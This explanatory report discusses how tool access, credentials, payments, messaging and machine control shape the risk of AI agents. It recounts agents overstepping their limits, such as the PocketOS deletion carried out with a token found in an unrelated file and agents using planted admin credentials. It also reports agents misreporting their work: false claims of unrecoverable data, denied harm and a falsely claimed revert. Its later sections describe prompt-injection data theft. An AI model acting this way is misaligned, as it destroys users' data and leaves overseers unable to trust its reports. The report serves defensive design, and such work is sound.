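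If every note counted as an action, a rule that the manager must approve all actions would have her approving notes all day. How long a note lasts and who reads it are better guides to whether it is an action. A note that disappears with the session can count as reasoning, while one that later sessions, other users or other agents will read is a write and needs write permission. Shah and Kathrotia take a similar approach. Their harness design lists memory writes separately from actions, but the harness records and checks both.

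How strict the check should be depends on which tools use the notes. The manager's assistant can pay people, so saving an account number needs almost as much care as making a payment. If the assistant only drafted replies for her to read, a false account number would be a nuisance, and she might catch it. She could avoid much of the checking by having the payment tool take account numbers only from a payee list that she keeps at the bank and the assistant can't edit.

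## Why do code execution, computer control and credentials stand out?

A payee list that the assistant can't edit protects the manager's money only if the payment tool is the assistant's only way into the bank. In her office, the assistant also has a script runner, which works under her user account on a computer where her browser is logged in to the bank. Unless the bank asks for a second proof of identity, a script could use that browser to transfer money to anyone, even if she disconnected the payment tool.

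Most tools let an agent do one kind of thing, but running code, controlling a computer or holding a credential can give it access to other systems, including some that nobody meant it to use.

### Access that leads to more access

A command line is a text interface for giving orders to a computer. An agent with one can do whatever its user account can do, such as reading files, installing software, starting other programs and contacting other machines. If a file it can read contains a password, the agent can use that too.

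An agent that controls a screen can use every open program and every website where the user is logged in, including those no one built a tool for. In September 2026, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent got into government health portals. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) simulated that case with five current models. The models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

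A credential grants the same rights wherever someone uses it. The service that receives a token checks whether it's valid, but usually can't tell whether an employee, a scheduled program or an agent sent it, or why.

For many jobs, a narrow tool could do the same work:

| Job | General access | Narrow tool | What the agent can no longer reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename scanned invoices | A script under the manager's account | A tool that renames files in one folder | Other files, programs and networks |
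| Check whether a tenant has paid | A browser logged in to the bank | A tool that returns recent transactions | Transfers, and every other logged-in site |
| Let the plumber into flat 12 | An administrator's token for the locks | A token for one door on one morning | Other doors and the lock settings |

Narrow tools also leave better records. If the assistant deletes an email through a mail tool, the log can show which one, but if it deletes a thousand through a script, the log may show only that a script ran. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a way to prove that an agent broke a promise about its conduct. In the case of Summer Yue's mailbox, if her agent deleted the emails through a command line, the proposed system could flag an unapproved command but not the deletions.

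Agents sometimes look for wider access after a refusal. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents database accounts with limited rights and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but they rarely came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. In a task designed to tempt them, the agents never found the credential, but they guessed at administrator identities in 127 of 288 trials. The database refused every guess. These were small models that run on a single machine, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that a low rate of misuse may mostly reflect how rarely agents find the means for it.

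### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, meaning the live one that its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

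1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that Railway would accept and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes.
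4. It sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service orders. Railway ran the command without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database and also the backups that Railway had made of it, so both disappeared. Crane says the call took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

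PocketOS probably recovered all or nearly all of its data, though accounts differ. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and its employee Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the data restored, but the claim that nothing is missing is Railway's own. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes about three months of data as permanently lost. In August, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) described what appears to be the same case and stated that the backups could not be recovered. These accounts of permanent loss probably rest on Crane's post, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway couldn't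 yet tell him whether it could recover anything.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It had already known that API deletions had no delay. In a Railway forum thread called *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

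The delay covers the deletion of a volume but not a destructive command inside a running database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data that way asked for the same rescue as PocketOS and was told in a reply that the two cases were very different. The delay can also confuse whoever is doing the deleting. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw that some volumes were still there, assumed the commands had failed, and kept repeating them.

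Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token was in effect an administrator's token. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit one to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token made it easy to give it more access than the job needed. Both may be right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens concern where a token works, while Crane needed a limit on what it could do, such as only editing domains. A token confined to the production system could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

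The agent needed both the command line and the token to delete the data. Railway would have rejected the same delete command without a usable token. If the agent had only had a narrow tool for changing settings in staging, it couldn't have searched unrelated files, found the token or contacted the API.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation that nobody can check against an actual motive. Agents' reports of their own conduct are also unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions and omitted or denied it in its final message in 77 of them.

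### Similar deletions before and after

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and builds software, deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community. SaaStr's founder had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent then told him the data was impossible to restore, but Replit's rollback feature restored it.

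Here the missing safeguard was a separate development database. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by building two copies of a similar project, one whose software tests used the production database and one whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the first copy, by running the tests to check their work. None did so in 15 sessions with the second. The result shows that a shared database is enough to cause this kind of loss, but it doesn't prove that Replit's agent ran the same command, because the researchers had to reconstruct details that the original reports left out.

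In a later accident of the same kind, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test system and destroyed its database, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab on 30 July 2026. Backups restored only part of the data. If the agent had held credentials for the test database alone, the same confusion would have destroyed only test data.

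| Date | What the agent deleted | Access that would have prevented it, if missing | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | SaaStr's production database | The production database, during development | The data, through Replit's rollback |
| February 2026 | The database of DataTalks.Club, with its automatic backups | Permission to destroy production infrastructure | The data, a day later, from a copy held by Amazon |
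| April 2026 | PocketOS's production database and its backups | A token that could delete volumes | All of it, according to Railway |
| July 2026 | A production database mistaken for a test one | Credentials for production | Part of it |

Explicit instructions have not reliably prevented harm so far, though clearer ones and more capable models might have prevented some of these losses. SaaStr's agent disobeyed a direct order, and PocketOS's agent broke a written rule against destructive commands. Wang and colleagues took simulations where models had already gone wrong and repeated the relevant rule in the user's message, but the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions.

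Such stories call for some caution because agents are easy to blame. In *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, Tom's Hardware blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season of television. Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated the loss and blamed human error. They also corrected details in 76 of the 253 incidents they collected.

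### What the benchmarks measure

Accidents that make the news don't show how often agents go wrong, so several groups have given agents ordinary tasks with a hazard nearby. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off the permission checks in four command-line products and tested the products for actions that went beyond the request, such as deleting unrelated files.

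*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control a screen. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a woman. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, so the agent has to combine them before it confirms the booking.

| Study | Access | Size of the test | Runs with harm or overstepping |
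|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Command line | 500 tasks, about 7,500 runs | 0.2% to 27.7%, by product and model |
| Wang and colleagues | Command line, browser, mail, wallets and others | 108 simulations of real incidents, five models | 18% to 33%, by model |
| Kaya and colleagues | Commands to nine kinds of database | 9,468 trials, six small models | 3.0% to 16.8%, by model, with default accounts |
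| Zhou and colleagues | Screen | 600 tasks, 11 models | At most 3.6% for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, 17.5% to 91.6% for the others |

Kaya and colleagues also cite SABER, a test of coding agents in which every model took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases. The rate of harmful actions barely differed between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

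The harness made a large difference to the command-line results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. Across the three models that all four products could run, OpenHands also finished slightly more tasks (74.8% against 69.9%), so its lower rate didn't come from doing less. The automatic scoring was somewhat too strict. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were acceptable, all in one type of task.

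Telling an agent which actions are allowed may help. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of permitted actions from 76 tasks, Claude Code's rate rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. In the larger set of tasks, which varied in other ways too, the effect for one of those models was under 3 points, compared with 17 in the 76 tasks.

Some of the best safety results for screen control came partly from agents not doing the work. Three of the five Anthropic and OpenAI configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at its low effort setting did better, completing 84% of the harmless tasks and causing harm in 3.6% of runs. Among the other general-purpose models, harm fell to between 1% and 22% when the user spelled out the danger in one sentence. They could recognise the danger but often didn't act on it when the facts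 were spread over several screens.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused an openly harmful request but complied when the instruction was harmless and the harm appeared only during the task.

The researchers put a hazard in all or most of the tasks behind these percentages, so the figures don't measure how often accidents happen in ordinary work. They also can't be compared with one another, because the studies count different things. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), another study of computer control, excludes ordinary mistakes from its definition of unintended behaviour, while Wang and colleagues include cases where an agent deletes the wrong database by accident.

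Most of these tests don't give an agent the same job with a general tool and then with a narrow one, which is a more serious gap for choosing tools. An agent with a simple booking tool might also put Mei Lin in the hot tub. The results show that agents with broad access make harmful mistakes, but not how many of them narrower access would have prevented.

Kaya and colleagues come closest to that comparison. They ran the same database tasks with the default account, often an administrator's, and with a limited account set up according to each vendor's advice. The limited account reduced permanent data loss on six of eight database systems, but the improvement was clear on only two. On four others, including the widely used PostgreSQL and MySQL, the agents lost almost as many of the original records as with the default account. With the limited account, they couldn't delete whole tables but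 could still delete rows, because ordinary work requires that. A third to just over half of those losses came from an instruction the researchers had planted in the data.

A narrow set of tools can still include a destructive operation. Railway's assistant works through a fixed set of tools and, according to Abdelwahab, holds destructive changes for the user to review. Yet johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, complained that it had deleted a database and its disk when asked only to analyse a connection error. Nobody has verified the complaint, but restricting an agent to a few tools can't rule out this kind of failure if one of them can delete data.

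### When broad access is worth having

A command line is useful to a coding agent because nobody can list beforehand every step it may need, such as searching a project, installing a library, running the tests or reading the error messages. Models can also already use common commands. Abdelwahab notes that most coding agents can use a command-line program without a formal description of it, whereas developers have to build, explain and maintain a custom tool. If the property manager wants 300 scanned leases sorted by flat and year, she is unlikely to find a ready-made tool, but the assistant can write a script in a minute.

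Much of this work is also reversible. Programmers keep code in version control, a system that stores every saved version of a project. If an agent ruins a file, the programmer can restore an earlier version, and if another computer has a copy of the history, even deleting the whole project does little harm. Asking for approval at each step would slow the agent down to prevent errors that take seconds to undo.

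Real products also do better than the headlines suggest. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through ten simulations of destructive accidents, three times each and without approval prompts. Nine of the ten accidents never recurred with either product. In the simulated code freeze, for example, both asked for permission before changing anything. The tenth accident recurred every time. The agents copied some files, checked the copies and deleted the originals, but they had copied only placeholders for files stored online.

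A clean record can be misleading, though. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their agents could also reach credentials for production databases, and two of the agents deleted production tables. Both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost any data and the company didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. The same access would have let the agents delete a customer table, and the outcome depended on which table the job involved.

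The argument based on version control holds as long as the agent can change only files whose history is stored elsewhere, and what it writes reaches other people only after a separate release step. The argument fails in several common situations.

Production systems hold data that version control doesn't store, so going back to yesterday's code won't restore the reservations that customers made this morning. Even when a rollback works, the interruption has already happened. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without changing any existing lines. The agent changed some anyway and falsely claimed to have put them back. It also added a library without checking that the library suited the service, and the service crashed. An emergency rollback restored the service, but the developer lost several hours.

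People usually keep secrets such as passwords and tokens out of version control on purpose. If an agent deletes the only copy of a production credential while tidying up, the damage is lasting because version control can't restore it. Publishing a secret is just as hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. An employee can take such a file down but can't delete the copies other people have already made.

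*Published packages* are software that other programs download and install, often automatically. If an agent publishes a faulty version, that version can keep running on many strangers' machines even if the owner withdraws it within the hour.

An agent can also destroy the history meant to protect the work. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* mentions an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that got a folder's name wrong and ran a command to delete the user's entire home directory. Any project history stored only in that directory would have been lost too. Limiting the agent's write access to the project folder would have prevented the accident while still letting it use a command line for its work.

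The manager can balance generality against safety separately for each tool. She could keep the script runner for sorting leases but run it under a separate user account that can read only copies of the leases and has no saved passwords or network access. If a supplier's website requires the assistant to control a browser, she could give it a browser profile logged in only to that site. The door locks are harder to restrict. If the lock company sells only one kind of token, and it opens every flat, she will have to let the plumber in herself or accept that a single wrong tool call could open any of them.

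## How do payments, messages and physical machines differ from other actions?

Payments, messages and commands to machines affect people, businesses or physical objects outside the systems the manager controls. PocketOS could recover its deleted database because its cloud provider held another copy, but a backup can't reverse a payment that has left a bank account, an email that a tenant has read, or a thief's entry into a flat. The manager needs someone else's cooperation to correct such a mistake, and sometimes nobody can help.

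Restoring a backup can cause a second mistake. Suppose the assistant pays the plumber on Friday morning, the office computer fails that afternoon, and the manager restores Thursday's records. The plumber's invoice now appears unpaid, so the assistant may pay it again. Before letting the assistant resume work, the manager has to compare the restored records with the bank statement and the sent mail.

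### How far a payment can be reversed

Credit and debit cards carry legal protections, and card companies have a process for helping customers get their money back, according to *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator. Cryptocurrency usually has no such protections. Someone who sends it to the wrong person can normally recover it only if that person sends it back.

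Instant bank transfers are closer to cryptocurrency than to card payments because they are hard to reverse. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?* says payments over two American instant networks are "final and irrevocable", and that there is no guarantee of recovering money sent to a wrong account number.

Since 7 October 2024, victims of scams that use Britain's instant transfers have been able to claim back up to £85,000 each time under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024). The regulator's *Specific Requirement 1 (Faster Payments APP scam reimbursement rules)* (2023) describes such a scam as one where a person uses fraud or dishonesty to get someone to send money to an account the sender doesn't control. If the assistant confuses two honest plumbers with similar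 names, there is no fraudster and so, apparently, no claim. The false account number in the assistant's notes did come from a fraudster, but a bank might argue that he deceived a program rather than "someone".

| Method | After an honest mistake | After a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Card | A dispute through the card company | A dispute through the card company |
| Instant bank transfer | The payee may return the money | In the UK, reimbursement up to a limit |
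| Cryptocurrency | The recipient may return the money | Usually nothing |

Disputing a card payment takes time, and the customer may lose if the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. But the payment method still makes a large difference to the cost of an error. If the manager recovered four in five mistaken card payments but only one in ten cryptocurrency payments, a $500 mistake would cost her an average of $100 by card and $450 in cryptocurrency.

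### How many agents can pay

Financial regulators are concerned that agents will make more irreversible payments. Criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Stein. Stein's census of public agent tools includes a case study of payments, which was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. The census belongs to joint work that the Bank of England and the UK AI Security Institute are continuing.

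Stein graded each server by how far it could go with a payment. Among servers with any payment function, those in the lowest grade only show information, such as past invoices. Servers in the next grade create a payment request for someone else to complete. The grade above that covers servers that pay through a company such as PayPal, and the highest covers those that pay directly, for instance by sending cryptocurrency. The number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

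That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payment servers therefore seem to have grown at about the same rate as agent tools overall, although the first figure counts servers and the second counts tools. Payment servers made up about 8% of all servers in the census. Six people who checked the language model's grades agreed with it 83% of the time (kappa = 0.42), so the exact count is uncertain. The count also shows how many servers are available, not how much money agents have moved.

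Regulators can use such counts as an early warning. A tool that let agents use a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, an official version followed in April, and Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website only in the middle of the year. A regulator watching GitHub would have had several months to decide which firms to interview or ask for usage data. Stein suggests that regulators also track agents' share of all transactions and whether their payments cluster in particular markets or at particular times. If many agents running on the same model withdrew money at once, they might cause a bank run, though Stein describes such dangers as mostly theoretical so far.

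### Caps, payee lists and signed mandates

A cap on each payment is the simplest safeguard, but it suits people better than agents. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, Munday (2026), a Bank of England staff member giving a personal view, expects agents to make smaller, faster and more frequent payments than people do. Payment systems rely on the same input always producing the same result, but an agent may phrase a request differently each time or retry a payment in unexpected ways. A daily limit would limit the total paid through small retries, each well under the $500 cap, but the manager also needs a payment system that won't pay the same invoice twice.

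OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. If the harness enforces a payment cap, a script can avoid it by reaching the bank through the manager's browser, whereas a cap that the bank enforces on the account applies however the payment is made.

Restricting the assistant to a payee list it can't edit prevents payments to strangers, but the assistant could still pay the wrong plumber on the list or overpay the right one.

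A list of approved vendors and a spending cap would not stop OpenAI's invoice agent from renewing the document-signing subscription, because the vendor is on the list and the price is under the cap. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone senior. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task, so that it can pay routine invoices but must get independent approval for a new contract.

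The property manager could build such a limit into the payment tool, which currently accepts any payee and any amount. The new version would accept only the number of an invoice she has approved, and would look up the payee and amount in records the assistant can't edit. The assistant could then pay for the boiler repair but not for the maintenance plan advertised at the bottom of the bill, because the plan has no approved invoice. The drawback is that she would have to approve each invoice before the assistant could pay it.

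That arrangement works inside one office. When an agent buys from a shop it has never dealt with, the shop also needs to know what the agent's user agreed to. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol announced by Google, tries to supply that proof with *mandates*, digital documents that carry a cryptographic signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the document. An early version has three types:

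- An *intent mandate* sets the conditions under which an agent may buy something while the user is away. The manager might sign one for a boiler valve that costs at most $300, from either of two suppliers.
- A *cart mandate* records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price, when the user is there to give it.
- A *payment mandate* informs the payment network and the card's issuer that an agent is involved, and whether a person was present.

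The precision of a mandate depends on the person who signs it. A mandate to pay for goods the company has already ordered would not cover the subscription renewal, but a mandate to keep the office software running would. A cart mandate proves that the user approved a purchase, though she may have approved it without reading it. The first version of AP2 covered cards and similar methods, in which the merchant collects the money, and these payments are the easiest to reverse. Its developers planned to add real-time bank transfers and digital currencies later.

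A precise mandate would also help after something goes wrong. Munday says that whoever deploys an agent keeps legal responsibility for what it does, but the loss may still fall on the customer, the merchant or the bank. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that under British payment rules, one would first have to establish whether the agent exceeded the authority its user gave it. That would be hard to settle if the agent's only instruction was to keep the invoices moving.

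Regulators have not settled these questions either. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the biggest issues include consent to multiple transactions and liability for erroneous or fraudulent ones (quoted by Pinsent Masons). She said in June that keeping a person involved in every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, and the Bank signalled that agents may need their own rules (Seers, 2026, for Reuters).

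### Promises and mass messages

An email from the office can cost the manager money even if the assistant makes no payment. Suppose the tenant in flat 12 complains that he has had no heating for a week, and the assistant apologises and offers him a month's rent. The manager never made that offer, but the tenant has it in writing from her address. Whether it binds her depends on local law and on what the tenant could reasonably believe. She can correct it, but then she has a dispute with an already unhappy tenant.

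A $500 payment cap would not have prevented this, because no money moves when the assistant makes the promise. If the rent is $1,200, the message commits her to more than twice the cap. A narrower messaging tool would let the assistant write freely about appointments but require fixed wording for anything that sets a price, waives a debt or ends a tenancy. The tool would fill in the amounts from her records. Fixed wording would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the assistant might still imply a discount in an ordinary email.

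Volume can also make an acceptable message harmful. One reminder about late rent is routine, but an assistant stuck in a loop could harass a tenant who has already paid by sending sixty in an afternoon before the manager noticed. Stein raises the larger risk that agents with phone-calling tools could flood emergency lines built for people.

A fraudster could do more damage with the messaging tool than with the payment tool. If a prompt injection got the assistant to ask forty tenants to pay next month's rent into a new account, the request would come from the office's real address, so tenants who checked the sender would find nothing wrong. If one in ten paid $1,200, the fraudster would collect $4,800 without touching the manager's account. The victims would be tenants who had no say in whether the office used an assistant.

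She can limit how many people the assistant writes to in an hour, and let it send attachments or bank details only to addresses she has approved. She can also have the mail service hold every outgoing message for ten minutes so that she can cancel it, but this only helps if someone checks the queue in that time.

### Passing authority to other agents

Some of the assistant's messages may go to other agents, and these messages can pass on authority as well as information. If the assistant asks the plumbing firm's booking agent to arrange whatever the boiler needs, the booking agent may order a new boiler. Each agent has followed the request it received, but the manager asked only for a repair.

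Spending limits can also multiply when an agent delegates work. Suppose the assistant may spend $500 on a job and divides the work among three helper agents, each with its own $500 limit. Together the helpers can spend $1,500, and if each starts three more with the same limit, the nine new helpers can spend another $4,500. Every agent's spending therefore has to count against a single limit for the whole job.

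OpenAI describes a way to keep authority from growing. When someone gives an agent a job, the system issues a token, a digital pass that records who asked for the work and what it is for. The agent exchanges this for narrower passes that expire quickly, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. A service that receives a request can then check which agent is acting, for whom, and within what limits. The booking agent, for example, could receive a pass to choose a repair time but not one to order equipment.

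Stopping a chain of agents is harder than stopping one. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If the manager switches off her assistant after it has handed a job to two other agents, she has to stop those two as well and withdraw their access, which she can do only if she has a record of where the work went. Munday describes a possible future where agents deal with each other through informal agreements, like regular customers at a bazaar. Such agreements would make it harder to trace a purchase back to anything a person approved.

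### Speed, force and faulty sensors

Agents can also operate robots, vehicles, laboratory equipment and building controls, where a wrong command can injure someone. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers relevant to AI systems that sense and act in the physical world. It stresses that these systems work with uncertain sensors and among moving people, so their failures can lead directly to physical harm.

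A machine can do damage in the time a language model takes to respond. A vehicle travelling at speed *v*, whose controller takes time *t* to react and whose brakes slow it at a rate *a*, needs this distance to stop:

**distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a***

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with good brakes (a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared) covers about 42 metres before it stops if it first waits two seconds for a model's answer. With a simple controller that reacts in a tenth of a second, it stops in about 15 metres. A language model can reasonably choose the destination, but something faster has to apply the brakes. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. This makes a low speed limit one of the most effective protections for a machine that works near people.

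Force matters for similar reasons. The same command may close a robot arm's gripper on a cardboard box or on a hand. The motor's controller can limit the harm by cutting the current when the gripper meets more resistance than the job requires, before the model receives any report of the problem.

Machines can cause damage without moving quickly or forcefully. A laboratory robot can ruin a year's samples by setting an incubator a few degrees too high, or start a dangerous reaction by adding the wrong liquid. If the property manager's assistant controlled the heating and turned it off in January, the pipes could freeze overnight.

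Sensor errors are particularly serious in machines because everything a machine does next depends on its sensor readings. Li and colleagues describe how one misidentified object can lead to faulty reasoning, an unsafe plan and then a dangerous movement. An attacker can cause such an error, for example by altering a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads it. Face recognition at an entrance is among the simplest systems in the survey, and an attacker can get in just by deceiving the camera.

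Ordinary faults can be just as harmful. If a sensor on an automatic gate misses one person in a hundred, and twenty people a day are in the way when the gate starts to close, it will miss someone about every five days. If a second sensor had the same error rate and failed independently, both would miss the same person only about once in sixteen months. But two cameras facing the same low sun would often fail together, so designers prefer to combine different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a pressure strip on the gate's edge.

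### Interlocks and emergency stops

Engineers protected people from machines long before language models existed, and many of their methods work no matter what commands the software sends. An *interlock*, for example, prevents a machine from running unless some physical condition holds. A microwave oven has door switches that break the heating circuit while the door is open, so the oven can't heat even if its software sends the command. A gate in the fence around an industrial robot can likewise cut power to the arm when someone opens it.

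An *emergency stop* is a button that cuts power to the motors, either immediately or after braking them, through a circuit separate from the program that chooses the movements. The button stays down until a person releases it, and the machine then needs a separate command to start again. An agent can't override the stop with a tool call unless it has a tool for resetting it. Some machines also have a *watchdog*, a timer that stops them if the controller's regular signal doesn't arrive. This helps when the software crashes or loses its connection, even if nobody is near the button.

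These protections are independent in the way OpenAI asks for when it measures what an agent can complete without another decision. They lose that independence if they are only software settings that the agent can change. For example, a speed limit stored in a file on the robot's computer doesn't bind an agent that can edit the file.

Stopping also isn't safe for every machine. A drone that loses power falls, a car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a chemical reaction may need its cooling pump to keep running, so the designer has to decide in advance which state is safest. Electric locks have this problem in a power cut, because people must be able to leave during a fire but burglars must not be able to walk in. A common solution is a handle that opens the door from the inside whatever the electronics do.

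Interlocks respond to physical conditions and don't check whether anyone wanted the action. A boiler's overheat cut-out will shut off the burner if the assistant sets the temperature dangerously high, but it won't stop the assistant from turning off the tenant's heating. The locks in the manager's buildings could work perfectly and still open flat 21 for a plumber who was supposed to visit flat 12.

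### Rare use and severe harm

Physical tools are still a small part of what agents use. Stein's census counted 664 tools for industrial and agricultural work and 199 for energy systems, together about 0.5% of the total, and 11 for cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds. The census classifies tools by the work they support, so these counts include programs that only analyse data, and some tools that move machines may be under other headings. It also leaves out equipment that companies connect privately. It includes public servers for navigating drones and managing medication, but most tools in high-stakes occupations supported the less dangerous parts of the job.

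There is little evidence on physical harm. Thousands of test runs have produced error rates for agents using command lines, databases and screens, but those rates don't apply to agents controlling a robot arm or a lock. Much of the research on machines studies deliberate attacks on their sensors. Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on computer vision, of which 14 alter something in the physical world, such as a sign or the lighting. They give "real-world data" as the test material for only four of the 29. Most of the others were tested on recorded images or in simulations such as CARLA, a simulator for driverless cars. Such tests can show that a vision system is easy to deceive, but not how often a machine in use will hurt someone.

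Low use reduces the expected number of accidents without making any of them less severe. It also means a clean record takes a long time to become reassuring. After *n* independent uses without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the true accident rate is below about 3/*n*. If the manager's assistant unlocks a door 500 times a year, two years without an accident would let the manager rule out only rates above roughly three in a thousand, which still allows one or two wrongly unlocked doors a year.

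## When are tools that are safe alone dangerous together?

Suppose a property office's AI assistant can read the office's email and open doors. Nobody outside the office can send commands to the door control directly, but anyone can email the office. A stranger could therefore open the doors by emailing an instruction that the model follows. An overseer who reviewed the two tools separately might approve both and miss this risk, because it comes from combining them.

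### The lethal trifecta

One such combination is the lethal trifecta, which Willison described in June 2025. It occurs when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send him the private data. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

Willison argues that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the trifecta easy to assemble, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes a single server is enough. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated on GitHub's official MCP server:

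1. The attacker posts a comment on a user's public project. It complains that the author isn't widely recognised, and asks for a new chapter about him and a list of everything else he is working on.
2. The user asks his agent to look at the comments on the project.
3. The agent reads the user's private projects and publishes a proposed change that names them.

The server was built to make each call. Willison found the same three ingredients in single servers from the database company Supabase and from Atlassian, which makes work-tracking software.

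Many of the cases he has collected are demonstrations by security researchers, so they show that such thefts are possible but not how often criminals commit them. In September 2025 he told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An email that gets the assistant to unlock flat 12 does harm without sending any information out of the office. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

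- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

To "change state" is to alter something, such as a record, a bank balance or a lock. The rule extends the trifecta to cover harm through actions as well as leaks, and access to sensitive systems as well as private data. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't work autonomously, and that its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

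The rule applies to each session separately because a new session starts with an empty context, with no planted instructions. That protection fails if the agent reloads notes it made from a stranger's email in an earlier session.

Meta took the name from a 2019 rule for programmers who work on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025) explains in *Chromium Docs* that their code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Both rules limit the damage from attacks that get past other defences.

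There was good reason to expect such attacks. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper from the same month by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against injections and similar attacks, and kept revising their attacks until they worked. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had stopped nearly every attack in their original published tests. Willison concluded that the Rule of Two was the best practical advice available.

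### Labelling the manager's tools

| Tool | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | No | Yes, through queries and page addresses |
| Mailbox reader | Yes | Yes | No |
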